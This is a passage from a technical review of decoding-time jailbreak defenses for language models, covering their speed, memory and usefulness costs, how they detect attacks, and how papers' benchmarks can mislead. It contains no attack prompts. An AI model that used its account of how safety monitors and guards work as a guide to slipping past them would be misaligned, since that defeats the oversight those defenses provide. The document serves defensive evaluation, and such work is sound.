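|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 1,399 |
| Steering, or monitoring with no alarm | 400 | 400 | 1,399 |
| SafeDecoding, first two tokens | 402 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Four answers in parallel | 1,597 | 400 | 2,596 |
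| Contrastive decoding, every token | 800 | 400 | 2,798 |
| Ten candidates per token, full network | 4,001 | 401 | 5,000 |

### One pass against two, measured

Dang and colleagues timed several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 90 prompts drawn equally from seven jailbreak attacks and two over-refusal sets. TERM, which needs only one pass per token, produced 45.03 tokens per second, or 94.3% of the undefended speed. Each token took about 22.2 milliseconds instead of 20.9, so a 400-token answer would take about 8.9 seconds instead of 8.4. TERM keeps a short record of its recent attention readings, so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens.

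TERM was about as fast as CAST and InferAligner, which also steer within a single pass, and, as expected, faster than ROSE and Self-CD, which need more passes. Dang and colleagues show the other methods' speeds only in a bar chart, so the order is more reliable than any exact ratio. Surgical was also slower than TERM, although it too needs just one pass. Edits and inefficient code also add time.

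The 94.3% may not include all of TERM's slowdown. TERM needs the model's attention weights, which the fastest attention software generally doesn't return. In a separate monitoring experiment, Dang and colleagues used a slower routine that does return them, but they don't specify which routine the undefended model used in the speed test. If it used the slower one, TERM's slowdown would be larger relative to a well-tuned server.

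### How a defended model can run faster than an undefended one

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by letting a small one guess ahead. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass. SSD, by Wang and colleagues, uses its safety-tuned small model for the drafts, so one model serves as both the drafter and the safety expert. Each round goes as follows:

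1. The small model writes three draft tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model reads the drafts in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities for all three positions.
3. At the first position, SSD mixes the two models' probabilities with SafeDecoding's formula, p + α(p′ − p), and picks the highest-scoring token.
4. If the pick matches the draft, SSD moves to the next position. If it differs, SSD keeps its own pick, discards the remaining drafts and starts a new round.

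A round therefore produces one to three tokens for one pass of the large model.

SSD also uses the drafts to detect possible jailbreaks. After every seven tokens, it calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and the mixture accepted. The two models tend to agree on harmless requests. On a jailbreak, the large model may start to comply while the small one drafts a refusal, which lowers the ratio.

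When the ratio is high, SSD uses a rule called Intersection, which considers only tokens that both models rank highly and mixes weakly (α = 0.3 on Llama 2). If none of the large model's top choices is in that shared set, SSD uses the large model's own list. When the ratio is low, SSD uses Union, which pools the ten most likely tokens from each model and mixes more strongly (α = 0.8 on Llama 2 and 2 on Vicuna), so SSD can choose a refusal even when the large model ranks it low.

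The threshold starts at 0.6, so five of the seven tokens must match. It falls by 0.1 each time the rule stays the same, because the models' tokens match more often as the answer grows, and it resets when the rule changes. Every answer begins under Intersection, so SSD cannot switch to the stronger rule until it has generated seven tokens. The paper's main text gives the match-ratio test correctly, but the pseudocode in its appendix reverses it.

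Wang and colleagues divided the average time per token with each defense by the average time without it. A value below 1 means the defended model is faster.

| | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Let s be the time of one small pass as a fraction of one large pass. A round takes 1 + 3s, and if it produces a tokens on average, the time per token relative to the undefended model is

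(1 + 3s) / a

The small model has 1.1 billion weights. If time scaled with size, s would be about 0.16 next to a 7-billion-weight model and 0.08 next to a 13-billion-weight one. A round would then have to produce about 1.65 and 1.77 tokens, respectively, to match the measured 0.89 and 0.71. Small models rarely run as fast as their size suggests, so the true token counts are probably somewhat higher. The larger model gains more mainly because the drafts take less time relative to its passes.

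The speedup also depends on how often the mixture accepts the drafts. If it accepts each draft with probability q, a round produces 1 + q + q² tokens on average, which is 1.75 when q is one half. At q = 0.2 the average is 1.24, and the 13-billion-weight model would run no faster. SSD should therefore be fastest on harmless requests, where the models agree, and slowest on jailbreaks. The speed test used ten prompts from each of five sets, three of which consist of attacks, so ordinary traffic may speed up more than the table shows.

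SSD saves time but increases total computation. At 1.77 tokens per round, a 400-token answer takes about 226 rounds, so the large model runs about 226 passes in sequence instead of the usual 400. But it processes three tokens in each round, including drafts that SSD then discards, which brings its total to about 1,680 tokens instead of 1,399. The small model adds further computation.

The comparison also favors SSD because the undefended model generated tokens one at a time, without speculative decoding. For operators who already use speculative decoding, which is faster, SSD's advantage may shrink or disappear. A drafter trained to refuse probably matches the large model less often than an ordinary drafter does.

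### Two small models in place of one

SSD mixes a weak model's predictions into every token, which is probably why it lowered Llama 2 13B's GSM8K score by almost a fifth. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running two small models: a base model and a copy tuned for safety. At each step, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the tuned copy's and adds a multiple of the difference to the large model's logits. If both small models are equally bad at arithmetic, the subtraction cancels most of the error and leaves the effect of safety tuning.

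The multiple grows when the two small models disagree about refusal words and shrinks with each token. Once it falls below one millionth, the method stops and the large model continues alone. With the published settings, the shrinking alone would take about 320 tokens to bring it that low, so the small models could run for most of a 400-token answer. If neither small model gives any refusal word a noticeable probability, the multiple is zero from the first token, and the only extra computation is the two small models' prefills.

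Based on their size, the small models should add very little computation even in the worst case. Those used with Qwen2-72B have 1.5 billion weights each and together add about 4% to the arithmetic per token, and those used with Llama-3-70B add about 3%. The measured speeds, in tokens per second, differ greatly from what one would expect from these small increases.

| | Qwen2-72B | Llama-3-70B, safety training removed |
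|---|---|---|
| No defense | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| SafeDecoding | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| SecDecoding, without speculative decoding | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| SecDecoding, with speculative decoding | 5.6 | 7.2 |

Without speculative decoding, SecDecoding cut Qwen2's speed by a third and Llama's by two thirds. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Each step has to wait for three models, and the software that passes results between them can easily take longer than the small models' arithmetic.

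The tuned small model can also draft for the large one, as in SSD. That made SecDecoding 2.2 times as fast on Qwen2 and 3.1 times as fast on Llama, enough to match or beat the undefended models. But the undefended models again ran without speculative decoding. If it made them 1.6 times as fast, they would be faster than the defended versions in both cases.

### Scoring candidates at every token

Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe RDS in *Root Defense Strategies*. It scores candidate tokens in the way counted earlier. At each step, RDS takes the model's most likely next tokens, computes the hidden state that would follow each one, and passes these states to a small classifier trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It then chooses the candidate the classifier rates safest.

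When RDS ran the full network on every candidate, Vicuna-7B's speed fell from 41.68 to 21.25 tokens per second. Across the five models tested, this version ran at 50% to 59% of the undefended speed. If it scored ten candidates per token, it must have processed them in parallel, because ten passes in sequence would have been about ten times slower.

The finished version is much faster, at 73.17 tokens per second on Vicuna-7B and 1.8 to 2.5 times the undefended speed across the five models. It predicts each candidate's hidden state with a small add-on, mainly a single layer, instead of the full network. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, so running ten candidates through one layer takes about a third of the arithmetic of one full pass.

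Zeng and colleagues call this speculative decoding, but it lacks the usual check, in which the large model reads every draft before accepting it, as in SSD. As they describe RDS, the full network reads the prompt and the add-on then produces the whole answer, with no later pass to correct it. Much of the speed therefore comes from using less of the model, which likely lowers quality. The average Just-Eval rating fell from 4.63 to 4.42 on Llama 2 and from 4.49 to 4.38 on Vicuna-13B. Zeng and colleagues report no math or coding scores, where the effect of a weaker network would probably be clearer.

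*Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAT, another method that reduces the computation needed for scoring. SEAT writes four answers in parallel, and a separate model with about a billion weights scores all the candidates for an answer's next token in a single pass. With ten candidates per token, this takes a tenth of the usual number of scoring passes. SEAT keeps a running average of the risk in each answer, refuses if all four become too risky, and otherwise returns the safest.

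| Type of prompt | Greedy decoding, no defense | SEAT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Just-Eval) | 22.8 s | 31.4 s | +38% |
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench) | 23.1 s | 25.3 s | +10% |
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 24.6 s | 22.7 s | −8% |
| Mixture of 70%, 20% and 10% | 23.3 s | 29.2 s | +25% |

SEAT is faster on harmful prompts, probably because it can stop and refuse before the answers are complete. On ordinary prompts, a user waits 38% longer, but the large model generates 1,600 tokens to return 400. Counting the prompt, it processes about 1.9 times as many tokens as it would without SEAT, and the scoring model reads roughly the same number. Tan and colleagues call the overhead an acceptable trade-off. That may be true for someone with a GPU to themselves, but an operator with a full server would give up capacity that could serve other users.

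### What a pass count leaves out

The same number of extra passes can produce very different measured slowdowns. SafeDecoding adds two passes per answer. On Vicuna-7B, Xu and colleagues measured 7% more time per token, as did Wang and colleagues, but Zeng and colleagues measured a 23% drop in tokens per second. Wang, Liu and colleagues found drops of 16% on Qwen2-72B and 58% on Llama-3-70B. Answer length probably explains part of the difference. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Self-Reminder slowed Vicuna-7B just as much as SafeDecoding did, although it only adds text to the prompt. Short refusals would have that effect because the prefill time is spread over only a few tokens.

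The extra memory a defense needs can matter more than the extra arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a separate expert of the same size takes up another 140. SafeDecoding can avoid most of that second 140 if the server keeps one copy of the weights and switches the expert's small add-on on and off. SecDecoding's two small models, with 1.5 billion weights each, take up 6 gigabytes in total.

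Contrastive decoding needs a second attention cache, which stores results for the tokens already processed, but not a second set of weights. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so the 1,399 tokens in the example take 183 megabytes, and contrastive decoding doubles that. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, the weights leave room for roughly 350 such conversations without the defense and 175 with it. SafeDecoding's expert also needs a cache, but the server can delete it after the second token.

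Decoding-time defenses can also slow a server by making batching less efficient. A busy server puts many users' requests into each pass, which works best when every request needs the same operation. With SafeDecoding, new requests need the expert while older ones don't. TrajGuard pauses one answer for a judge while the others continue, and SSD can accept a different number of tokens for each user. The server has to split the batch or make some requests wait. Speculative decoding, parallel answers and side-by-side contrastive runs all depend on spare capacity, so their speed on an idle GPU is a poor guide to their speed on a full one. Measuring tokens per second across all users at a realistic load, with and without the defense, would show the actual slowdown.

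Building a defense also takes computation, which per-token speeds don't include. In Wang and colleagues' test, Deep-Align has a time ratio of 1.00 because all its extra computation goes into retraining the large model beforehand. SSD trains its small model instead, and SafeDecoding's expert takes under a minute to train. TrajGuard needs no training, but the researchers ran 18,000 instructions through the model to map the harmless and harmful regions.

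These computations are done once, so over millions of requests they add little per answer. They must be repeated whenever the main model changes, though SSD may be able to reuse its small model if the new model has the same vocabulary. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a small Llama model to steer Qwen2, which has a different vocabulary, by translating each token's probability from one vocabulary to the other. This blocked most attacks, but when the two model families tended to word refusals differently, the correction occasionally lowered the probability of both wordings.

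## Measuring the delay a user sees

The number of extra passes measures how much computation a defense adds, but a user's wait also depends on when those passes run. An extra pass before the first word delays everything the user sees, while one in the middle of a long answer may go unnoticed. A single average time does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Four measures of speed

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It covers any wait in a queue, the prefill, and whatever the defense does before it releases a token. Time between tokens is the gap from each token to the next. Total time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token. For an answer of n tokens, the three are related as follows:

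total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × average time between tokens

Throughput is the number of tokens generated per second, either for one answer or across all the answers a server is generating at once. Handling more users in each pass can raise the server's total throughput, but it usually slows each user's answer.

In a chat, the time to first token matters most. At 20 milliseconds per token, a model writes 50 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. If a defense doubles the time per token to 40 milliseconds, the text still appears faster than most people can read it. An extra two seconds of blank screen before the first token is much easier to notice. Someone who needs the whole answer before using it, such as a programmer waiting for a complete file, cares more about total time.

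Reasoning models complicate this because they may write thousands of private tokens before the answer starts. The useful measure for them is the time to the first visible token. It should be reported with a quality score, since a defense can shorten it by stopping the reasoning. SafeDecoding probably did this when it cut Qwen3.5-4B's response time from 72 to 32 seconds.

In batch work, such as labeling a million documents overnight, no user is waiting for each answer. The server's total throughput determines when the job finishes and how much it costs.

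Agents are programs that call a model many times to finish a task, for example to read files, run commands and check the results. Each call usually has to wait for the previous one to finish, so the total time per call matters and small delays add up.

### What the average time per token hides

Papers on decoding-time defenses often report ATGR, the average token generation time ratio, which Xu and colleagues defined for SafeDecoding:

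ATGR = average time per token with the defense ÷ average time per token without it

SafeDecoding measures time per token because defended and undefended answers differ in length. The time per token with the defense, divided by the time without it, was 1.07 on Vicuna and 1.03 on Llama 2. The paper calls the extra time negligible.

Such a figure can leave out a longer wait for the first token, as an example with assumed timings shows. Suppose the prefill takes 200 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt, each later pass takes 20 milliseconds, and the main model and the safety expert run one after the other. Without a defense, a 400-token answer takes 200 + 399 × 20 = 8,180 milliseconds. With SafeDecoding, both models have to process the prompt before the user sees anything, so the time to first token doubles from 200 to 400 milliseconds. The second token takes two passes, or 40 milliseconds,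 and the main model generates the other 398 alone. The total is 400 + 40 + 7,960 = 8,400 milliseconds, only 1.027 times the original.

| Answer length | No defense | SafeDecoding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 580 ms | 800 ms | 1.38 |
| 100 tokens | 2,180 ms | 2,400 ms | 1.10 |
| 400 tokens | 8,180 ms | 8,400 ms | 1.03 |
| 2,000 tokens | 40,180 ms | 40,400 ms | 1.01 |

In every row, the defense adds 220 milliseconds and doubles the time to first token. The ratio changes only with answer length, which could explain the gap between SafeDecoding's two published figures. With these timings, ATGR would be 1.07 for answers of about 150 tokens and 1.03 for answers of about 360.

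Agents slow down more than the published ratios suggest, because many of their calls have long prompts and short outputs. If each call produces 50 tokens, the total time per call rises 19%, from 1,180 to 1,400 milliseconds. A task with 50 calls in a row then takes 70 seconds instead of 59.

Stored results can widen the gap further. Many servers keep what the main model computed for the earlier part of a conversation, so that each new call processes only the new text. A server can save memory by deleting the expert's results after the second token, but then the expert has to process the whole history again on the next call. With a history of 10,000 tokens, 500 new ones and the same prefill speed, the main model takes 100 milliseconds and the expert 2,100, so the time to first token rises from 100 to 2,200 milliseconds. Keeping the expert's results would avoid most of this delay but take about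 1.4 gigabytes of memory per conversation on a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

If the two models run in parallel on separate GPUs, the time to first token stays close to 200 milliseconds and the total close to 8,180 milliseconds, plus the few milliseconds needed to combine the two sets of probabilities. The operator has to pay for the second GPU. On one shared GPU, running the models in parallel removes most of the 20-millisecond delay at the second token. It may remove little of the 200-millisecond delay at the first token, because a long prefill can already use most of the GPU's capacity.

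### The 80 prompts behind 1.07

Xu and colleagues measured ATGR on 10 prompts from each attack method and 20 harmless prompts from Just-Eval. They tested six jailbreak attacks, so the sample probably had 80 prompts, three quarters of them jailbreaks. In ordinary traffic, by contrast, few requests are attacks.

The mix matters because the defense changes what the model writes. Most of the jailbreaks worked on undefended Vicuna and failed with SafeDecoding, so the comparison is between full harmful answers and refusals. In the assumed timings, an undefended model takes 20.45 milliseconds per token to write a 400-token answer and 21.8 to write a 100-token refusal, so the shorter response alone adds 7%.

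With SafeDecoding, that 100-token refusal takes 24 milliseconds per token. This is 17% slower per token than the 400-token answer it replaces, but the total time is 71% shorter. A user with a harmless question waits twice as long for the first word and 2.7% longer for the whole answer, and neither comparison measures that delay.

The formula also does not specify how to average. Suppose the test has one 400-token answer and one 20-token answer, with the timings in the table above. Dividing total time by total tokens gives an ATGR of 1.05, while calculating the time per token for each answer and then averaging gives 1.23. Both are reasonable interpretations of "average time per token".

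Another entry in Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that refusals did affect the figures. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look like gibberish, has an ATGR of 0.88 on both models. The filter adds a check before generation, so it cannot make the model write faster. But it returns a fixed refusal when it rejects a prompt, and it stopped every prompt with an optimized suffix while leaving the success rates of the other five attacks unchanged. If those ten prompts took almost no time and the other 70 took as long as usual, the average would be 70/80, or 0.875, which rounds to the published 0.88. This explanation is an inference. For Self-Examination, in which the model checks its own output, Xu and colleagues did correct for canned refusals by timing the original answer instead.

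The SafeDecoding paper also excluded from its comparison any defense that at least doubled ATGR. It kept Paraphrase, which had an ATGR of 1.80 on Vicuna and 2.15 on Llama 2, perhaps because the average is just under 2. Including slower methods would have made SafeDecoding look better. But without them, the list doesn't show how slow jailbreak defenses can get, and readers who take its range as typical will underestimate the delay.

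### Why refusals make a defense look fast

Short refusals raise the average time per token, but they lower the total time.

Long and colleagues timed harmful and harmless queries separately, which makes the effect visible. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 image-and-text model, on 50 queries of each kind. Some of the average times per query are below.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | Harmful queries | Harmless queries |
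|---|---|---|
| No defense | 3.51 s | 3.56 s |
| SafeDecoding | 3.33 s | 3.80 s |
| Safety fine-tuning | 2.92 s | 4.36 s |
| Image flipped upside down | 3.28 s | 4.15 s |
| Extra text inserted in the prompt | 3.69 s | 3.36 s |

SafeDecoding made responses to harmless queries 7% slower and responses to harmful ones 5% faster. Long and colleagues attribute the speedup to short refusals. Averaged over all 100 queries, the slowdown is 0.03 seconds, or less than 1%. A test with equal numbers of harmless and harmful queries would therefore have shown almost no delay.

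The other rows show how uncertain the 7% slowdown attributed to SafeDecoding is. Harmless queries took 22% longer after safety fine-tuning, which changes the weights beforehand and should not affect the time per token. They took 17% longer when the image was flipped, which takes almost no computation, and were 6% faster when text was inserted. Most of these changes must come from differences in answer length or measurement noise. Because they are about as large as the SafeDecoding slowdown or larger, a test on fifty queries with freely varying answers cannot measure a 7% effect.

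Readers can separate the effect of answer length from a defense's own delay when a paper reports the length. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) timed two defenses on ten open models that take spoken requests: VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the audio before the model runs, and a system prompt urging caution. Neither acts during decoding, but refusals distort their timing in the same way. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and grouped them by whether all ten models rejected or answered them.

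Rejected requests took 2.79 seconds on average without a defense, 1.96 with VoiceShield and 2.38 with the cautious prompt. VoiceShield blocked 46% of its rejected requests with a fixed reply that needed no generation. The prompt shortened the average refusal from 78 tokens to 52.

| Requests all ten models answered | No defense | VoiceShield | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 23 | 14 | 2 |
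| Average answer length | 276 tokens | 296 tokens | 222 tokens |
| Screening | none | 0.136 s | none |
| Model | 5.352 s | 5.763 s | 4.051 s |
| LLM judge | 0.993 s | 0.673 s | 0.402 s |
| Reported total | 6.345 s | 6.573 s | 4.453 s |

By the reported totals, VoiceShield makes answers 3.6% slower, but those totals include the time an LLM judge took to grade each answer, which no user waits for. Without the grading time, the slowdown is 10%. Most of that is because the answers in the VoiceShield group happen to be 7% longer. The models generated text at almost the same speed, taking 19.4 milliseconds per token without the guard and 19.5 with it. The guard itself adds 0.136 seconds, about 2.5% of the undefended model's time.

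The cautious prompt's apparent 30% speedup is based on only two requests. The prompt made the models refuse 46% of the harmless requests, compared with 17% without a defense, so there were few that all ten models answered. Feng and colleagues conclude that lower latency should be read together with refusal rates and output length.

Defenses can make responses faster even when every request is ordinary. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) timed Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Adding Self-Reminder's safety instructions to the prompt cut the average response time by 0.51 seconds, and adding ten example refusals as well cut it by 0.88 seconds. Longer prompts take more time to process, so the time saved almost certainly came from shorter answers. Quality also fell, by 6.7% and 13.9% respectively, averaged over three models. The quality score corrects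 for answer length, so a judge's preference for long answers should not explain the loss.

Such savings can also hide a real delay from anyone who looks only at response time. One of Luo and Han's combinations, which puts four guard models with 35 billion weights in total around the main model, added 0.48 seconds. Inserting Self-Reminder between the input and output guards made the system 0.03 seconds faster than it was with no defense, but increased the quality loss from 7.8% to 10.2%.

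Timing a defense under attack introduces another bias. Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) point out in *Capability-Routed Guard* that automated attacks stop once they succeed, so a weaker defense can look faster because the attack ends sooner. When they tested their own defense, a wrapper around a commercial model, they timed only the harmful prompts that each method had stopped.

Timing only blocked attacks removes the reward for failing early, but it also means the methods are timed on different prompts. Against one attack, which hides the harmful goal in a long chain of reasoning, the paper's wrapper stopped 88% of attempts and a rival called IntentionReasoner stopped 45%. The wrapper also saves time by blocking many prompts before the main model runs. A harmless request, however, has to go through a smaller model that analyzes it, then the main model, and then an audit of the answer, so the times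 for blocked attacks are a poor guide to the delay ordinary users see.

### Percentages and seconds

A small percentage slowdown may depend more on the model than on the defense. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) timed a defense that scores each request with a small classifier. The defense answers low-risk requests normally, refuses high-risk ones, and adds harmless example conversations to the prompt for those in between. It does not change decoding, but they timed it on five models of different sizes.

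| Model | No defense | With the defense | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 s | 0.87 s | 0.13 s | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 s | 1.11 s | 0.15 s | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 s | 1.52 s | 0.18 s | 13.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.11 s | 2.34 s | 0.23 s | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 s | 3.13 s | 0.27 s | 9.4% |

The increase falls from 17.6% to 9.4% as the models get slower, while the added time doubles. The researchers attribute the falling percentage to the classifier, which takes about the same time whatever model it protects, but a constant delay would not have doubled. A straight line fits the five points almost exactly, with a fixed delay of about 0.09 seconds plus about 6.5% of the undefended time. The classifier could account for the fixed part, and the added examples, which larger models take longer to read, could account for the proportional part.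 If the pattern held, the increase would level off near 6.5% on still slower models.

This helps predict how other defenses will scale. A small classifier or drafting model becomes a minor part of the total as the main model grows. SafeDecoding's expert is a copy of the main model, so it grows too, and running the two in sequence should double the time to first token at any size. A percentage slowdown measured on a 7-billion-weight model can therefore be too high for larger models with one defense and about right with another.

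Percentages also depend on the hardware. If a GPU runs the main model twice as fast, a fixed 0.09-second check is twice as large a percentage of the undefended time. A report should give the added milliseconds, the undefended time and the GPU so that readers can work out the percentage for their own setup.

### Where to put the clock

Total time can hide a long wait, just as an average per token can. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that checks the request with separate model calls while the main model is writing. One call turns the request into a structured summary, another rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and a third looks for information lost in the process, which can indicate a disguised request. A separate call judges the original request directly. The system holds the answer back until the verdict arrives, so the slower of the two sides determines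 the delay.

Suppose the check takes 3 seconds and runs at the same time as the answer, which takes 8.18 seconds. The check adds nothing to total time, but a user who would have started reading after 0.2 seconds now waits at least 3 seconds. If the system releases only finished answers, as Yin and colleagues' description suggests, the user waits the full 8.18 seconds. For a 20-token answer, total time rises from 0.58 to 3 seconds. The check also takes longer for long requests, because it rebuilds the request by generating it again, at least in condensed form.

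Total time can also understate the delay users see with some decoding-time defenses. SEAT, which generates four answers in parallel and returns the safest, added 38% to the total time on ordinary prompts. But if it shows nothing until it has chosen an answer, the wait for the first word grows from a fraction of a second to about half a minute. Evaluations should therefore record when each token becomes visible to the user.

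### A measurement protocol

The following steps would give timings that separate the defense from the length of its answers.

1. Use harmless requests from the service's own traffic for the main result. Time attacks separately and never average the two, and give the refusal rate for both.
2. Fix the answer length. Make the software ignore the end token and stop at, say, 20 and 400 tokens, with and without the defense. Use prompts that both versions answer, because a refusal forced to continue for 400 tokens is unlike any real text and can change how often a defense intervenes.
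3. Repeat the test with natural answer lengths and report the average number of tokens. Any change in time that disappears at fixed length comes from shorter or longer answers.
4. Discard the first requests after starting the server, which are slow while the software loads and prepares itself. Clear stored prompt results between runs, or the second run will skip prefills that the first one had to do.
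5. Run each version several times, alternating between them, so that a GPU that slows down as it heats up doesn't penalize whichever version ran last.
6. Record the time at which each token reaches the user. Leave out the time that judges take to grade the answers.
7. Test on an idle server and again at a realistic load. Send requests at a steady rate, whether or not earlier ones have finished. If each request waits for the one before it, a slow server simply receives fewer requests, and the queue that real users would face never forms.
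8. Report the median and the 95th percentile, the time that the slowest 5% of requests exceed, for both the time to first token and the longest gap between tokens.

The 95th percentile matters most for defenses that act only on some requests. Suppose a defense pauses one answer in ten for two seconds while it checks for harm. One user in ten sees the text freeze, and the 95th percentile of the longest gap grows by two seconds. But the average delay is 0.2 seconds, which sounds acceptable, and the median delay is zero.

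Measuring the slowest responses takes many more prompts than measuring the average. In a sample of 20 harmless prompts, like Xu and colleagues', the slowest 5% is a single request. With 200 requests, sampling error means that the measured 95th percentile could fall anywhere from about the true 92nd percentile to the 98th. With 1,000, the range narrows to between about the 93.5th and the 96.5th. Timing the same 20 prompts 50 times also gives 1,000 measurements, but the repeats show only how much the machine varies, not how the defense handles the long documents, short questions and odd formats that a thousand different users would send.

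## How to read the cost figures in a paper

Most papers on jailbreak defenses report far fewer measurements than the previous sections recommend. A typical paper gives an attack success rate, a score on one usefulness test and perhaps a refusal rate, and some papers combine these into a single number. All of these figures can be accurate and still mislead readers about how the defense would affect a working service.

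### Why a usefulness score can stay flat

*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces USEBench, a benchmark that measures usefulness, safety and over-refusal on separate sets of prompts. The usefulness set has 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. The model has to reason through the options and answer in a fixed format, and any other format counts as wrong. The safety set combines 520 harmful requests with six jailbreak methods. The over-refusal set has 500 prompts from An and colleagues' PHTest, half labeled harmless and half controversial, and partial refusals count as refusals.

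The paper tested seven defenses on seven models. One defense rejects prompts that look like gibberish, four change the prompt, and two retrain the model. These results are for one of the simplest, a safety reminder added to the prompt.

| Model | Exam accuracy, no defense | Exam accuracy, reminder | Sensitive prompts refused, no defense | Sensitive prompts refused, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
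| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 82% | 9% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 66% | 8% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48% | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 64% | 19% | 76% |

New refusals cluster on prompts that the model was already close to refusing, and an exam with questions about anatomy or tax law has hardly any of those. The exam scores alone would therefore support the claim that the reminder preserves usefulness. GPT-4 even gained five points, perhaps because the prompt-based defenses made its reasoning 34% longer on average.

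The refusal figures also need care, because refusing a controversial prompt is not always a mistake. With the reminder, GPT-4's refusals rose from about 45 to 110, and all the additional ones could have been on the 250 controversial prompts. Llama 3's rose from about 95 to 380, so even if it refused every controversial prompt, it must have refused at least 130 of the 250 harmless ones, or 52%. Without the reminder, it refused at most 38% of the harmless prompts.

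Exam accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 18% without a defense, largely because it did not follow the answer format. SafeUnlearn, which retrains a model to remove harmful knowledge, raised the model's score to 50% by making it follow the format. Refusals of sensitive prompts also rose, from 7% to 42%.

None of the seven defenses acts at decoding time, but the problem comes from the choice of test prompts, so it affects decoding-time defenses too. For example, Dang and colleagues tested InferAligner, which steers activations during generation. A judge compared its answers to everyday instructions with those of the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, and InferAligner's answers won 47.2% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. Yet with InferAligner, the model refused 19.5% of harmless sensitive prompts, up from 5.6%.

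### Problems with combined scores

Mai and colleagues combine their three results into a score called USEIndex. They multiply the share of exam questions answered correctly, the share of attacks blocked and the share of sensitive prompts answered, then take the cube root. A very poor result on one measure pulls this score down more than it would a plain average, even if the other two results are good. CST, a retraining method that made Llama 3 refuse 95% of the sensitive prompts, scored only 0.31.

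However, the comparison behind that score is uneven, because the undefended score of 0.63 averages all seven models, while the researchers ran CST only on Llama 3. Llama 3's undefended score works out at about 0.80 from its published figures, so CST lowered the score more than it appears from the table. SafeUnlearn has the highest score, 0.65, but it ran only on Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna, and much of the result comes from Mistral's better formatting. If Mistral's accuracy had stayed at 18%, SafeUnlearn would have scored about 0.57, below all four prompt-based defenses.

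Dang and colleagues use a simpler score for TERM, the percentage of attacks blocked minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. On Qwen3-14B it rose from 69.84 to 71.74 because the share of attacks blocked went up by 6.43 points while over-refusal went up by 4.53 points, from 2.87% to 7.40%. The score gives equal weight to a point of each. For anyone who thinks a point of over-refusal is at least one and a half times as bad as a point of attack success, the undefended model is better. Dang and colleagues note, about a similar result on Gemma-3-4B, that a higher score does not mean both measures improved.

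Adding speed to the score can make matters worse. Mia and colleagues give equal weight to security, utility and efficiency, after rescaling each metric between the worst and best results for that model. SafeDecoding and the undefended Qwen3.5-4B both score 84.5. The three parts can be recalculated from the published tables:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Security | Utility | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
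| No defense | 97.1 | 93.5 | 62.8 | 84.5 |
| SafeDecoding | 87.1 | 70.0 | 96.3 | 84.5 |

SafeDecoding offset its losses on security and utility by using less time and fewer tokens. Reasoning tokens alone account for 30% of the efficiency score, and the model had almost stopped reasoning, which raised that score but probably made its answers worse.

A combined score is still useful for sorting a long list of defenses. Before relying on a small difference in scores, though, a reader should look up the separate figures, check that every defense ran on the same models, and work out what weights would reverse the ranking.

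### Counting requests instead of percentages

Attack success and over-refusal are percentages of different groups of requests, and in most services harmless requests that sound sensitive probably far outnumber attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, 20,000 are harmless but sound sensitive, and 979,000 are ordinary.

Dang and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, ROSE increased the share of attacks blocked from 38.14% to 79.86% and the share of harmless sensitive prompts refused from 5.60% to 9.53%.

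- Additional attacks that fail: 1,000 × 0.4172 ≈ 417
- Additional harmless requests refused: 20,000 × 0.0393 = 786

The defense looks ten times better than its cost in percentage points, but it refuses almost two more harmless requests for every additional attack it stops. The two counts are equal when

sensitive harmless requests ÷ attacks = 0.4172 ÷ 0.0393 ≈ 10.6

The assumed mix has 20 such requests per attack, so the refusals outnumber the blocked attacks. ROSE can still be a good choice, because the two outcomes are not equally serious. With this mix, it is worth using if stopping one attack matters more than avoiding about 1.9 unnecessary refusals. That is clearly true for an attack that would have produced working instructions for a weapon, but it may not be for one that would have produced a rude poem.

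The same mix makes TERM's result on Qwen3-14B look quite different from its combined score.

| | ROSE on Llama-3.1-8B | TERM on Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Additional attacks that fail | 417 | 64 |
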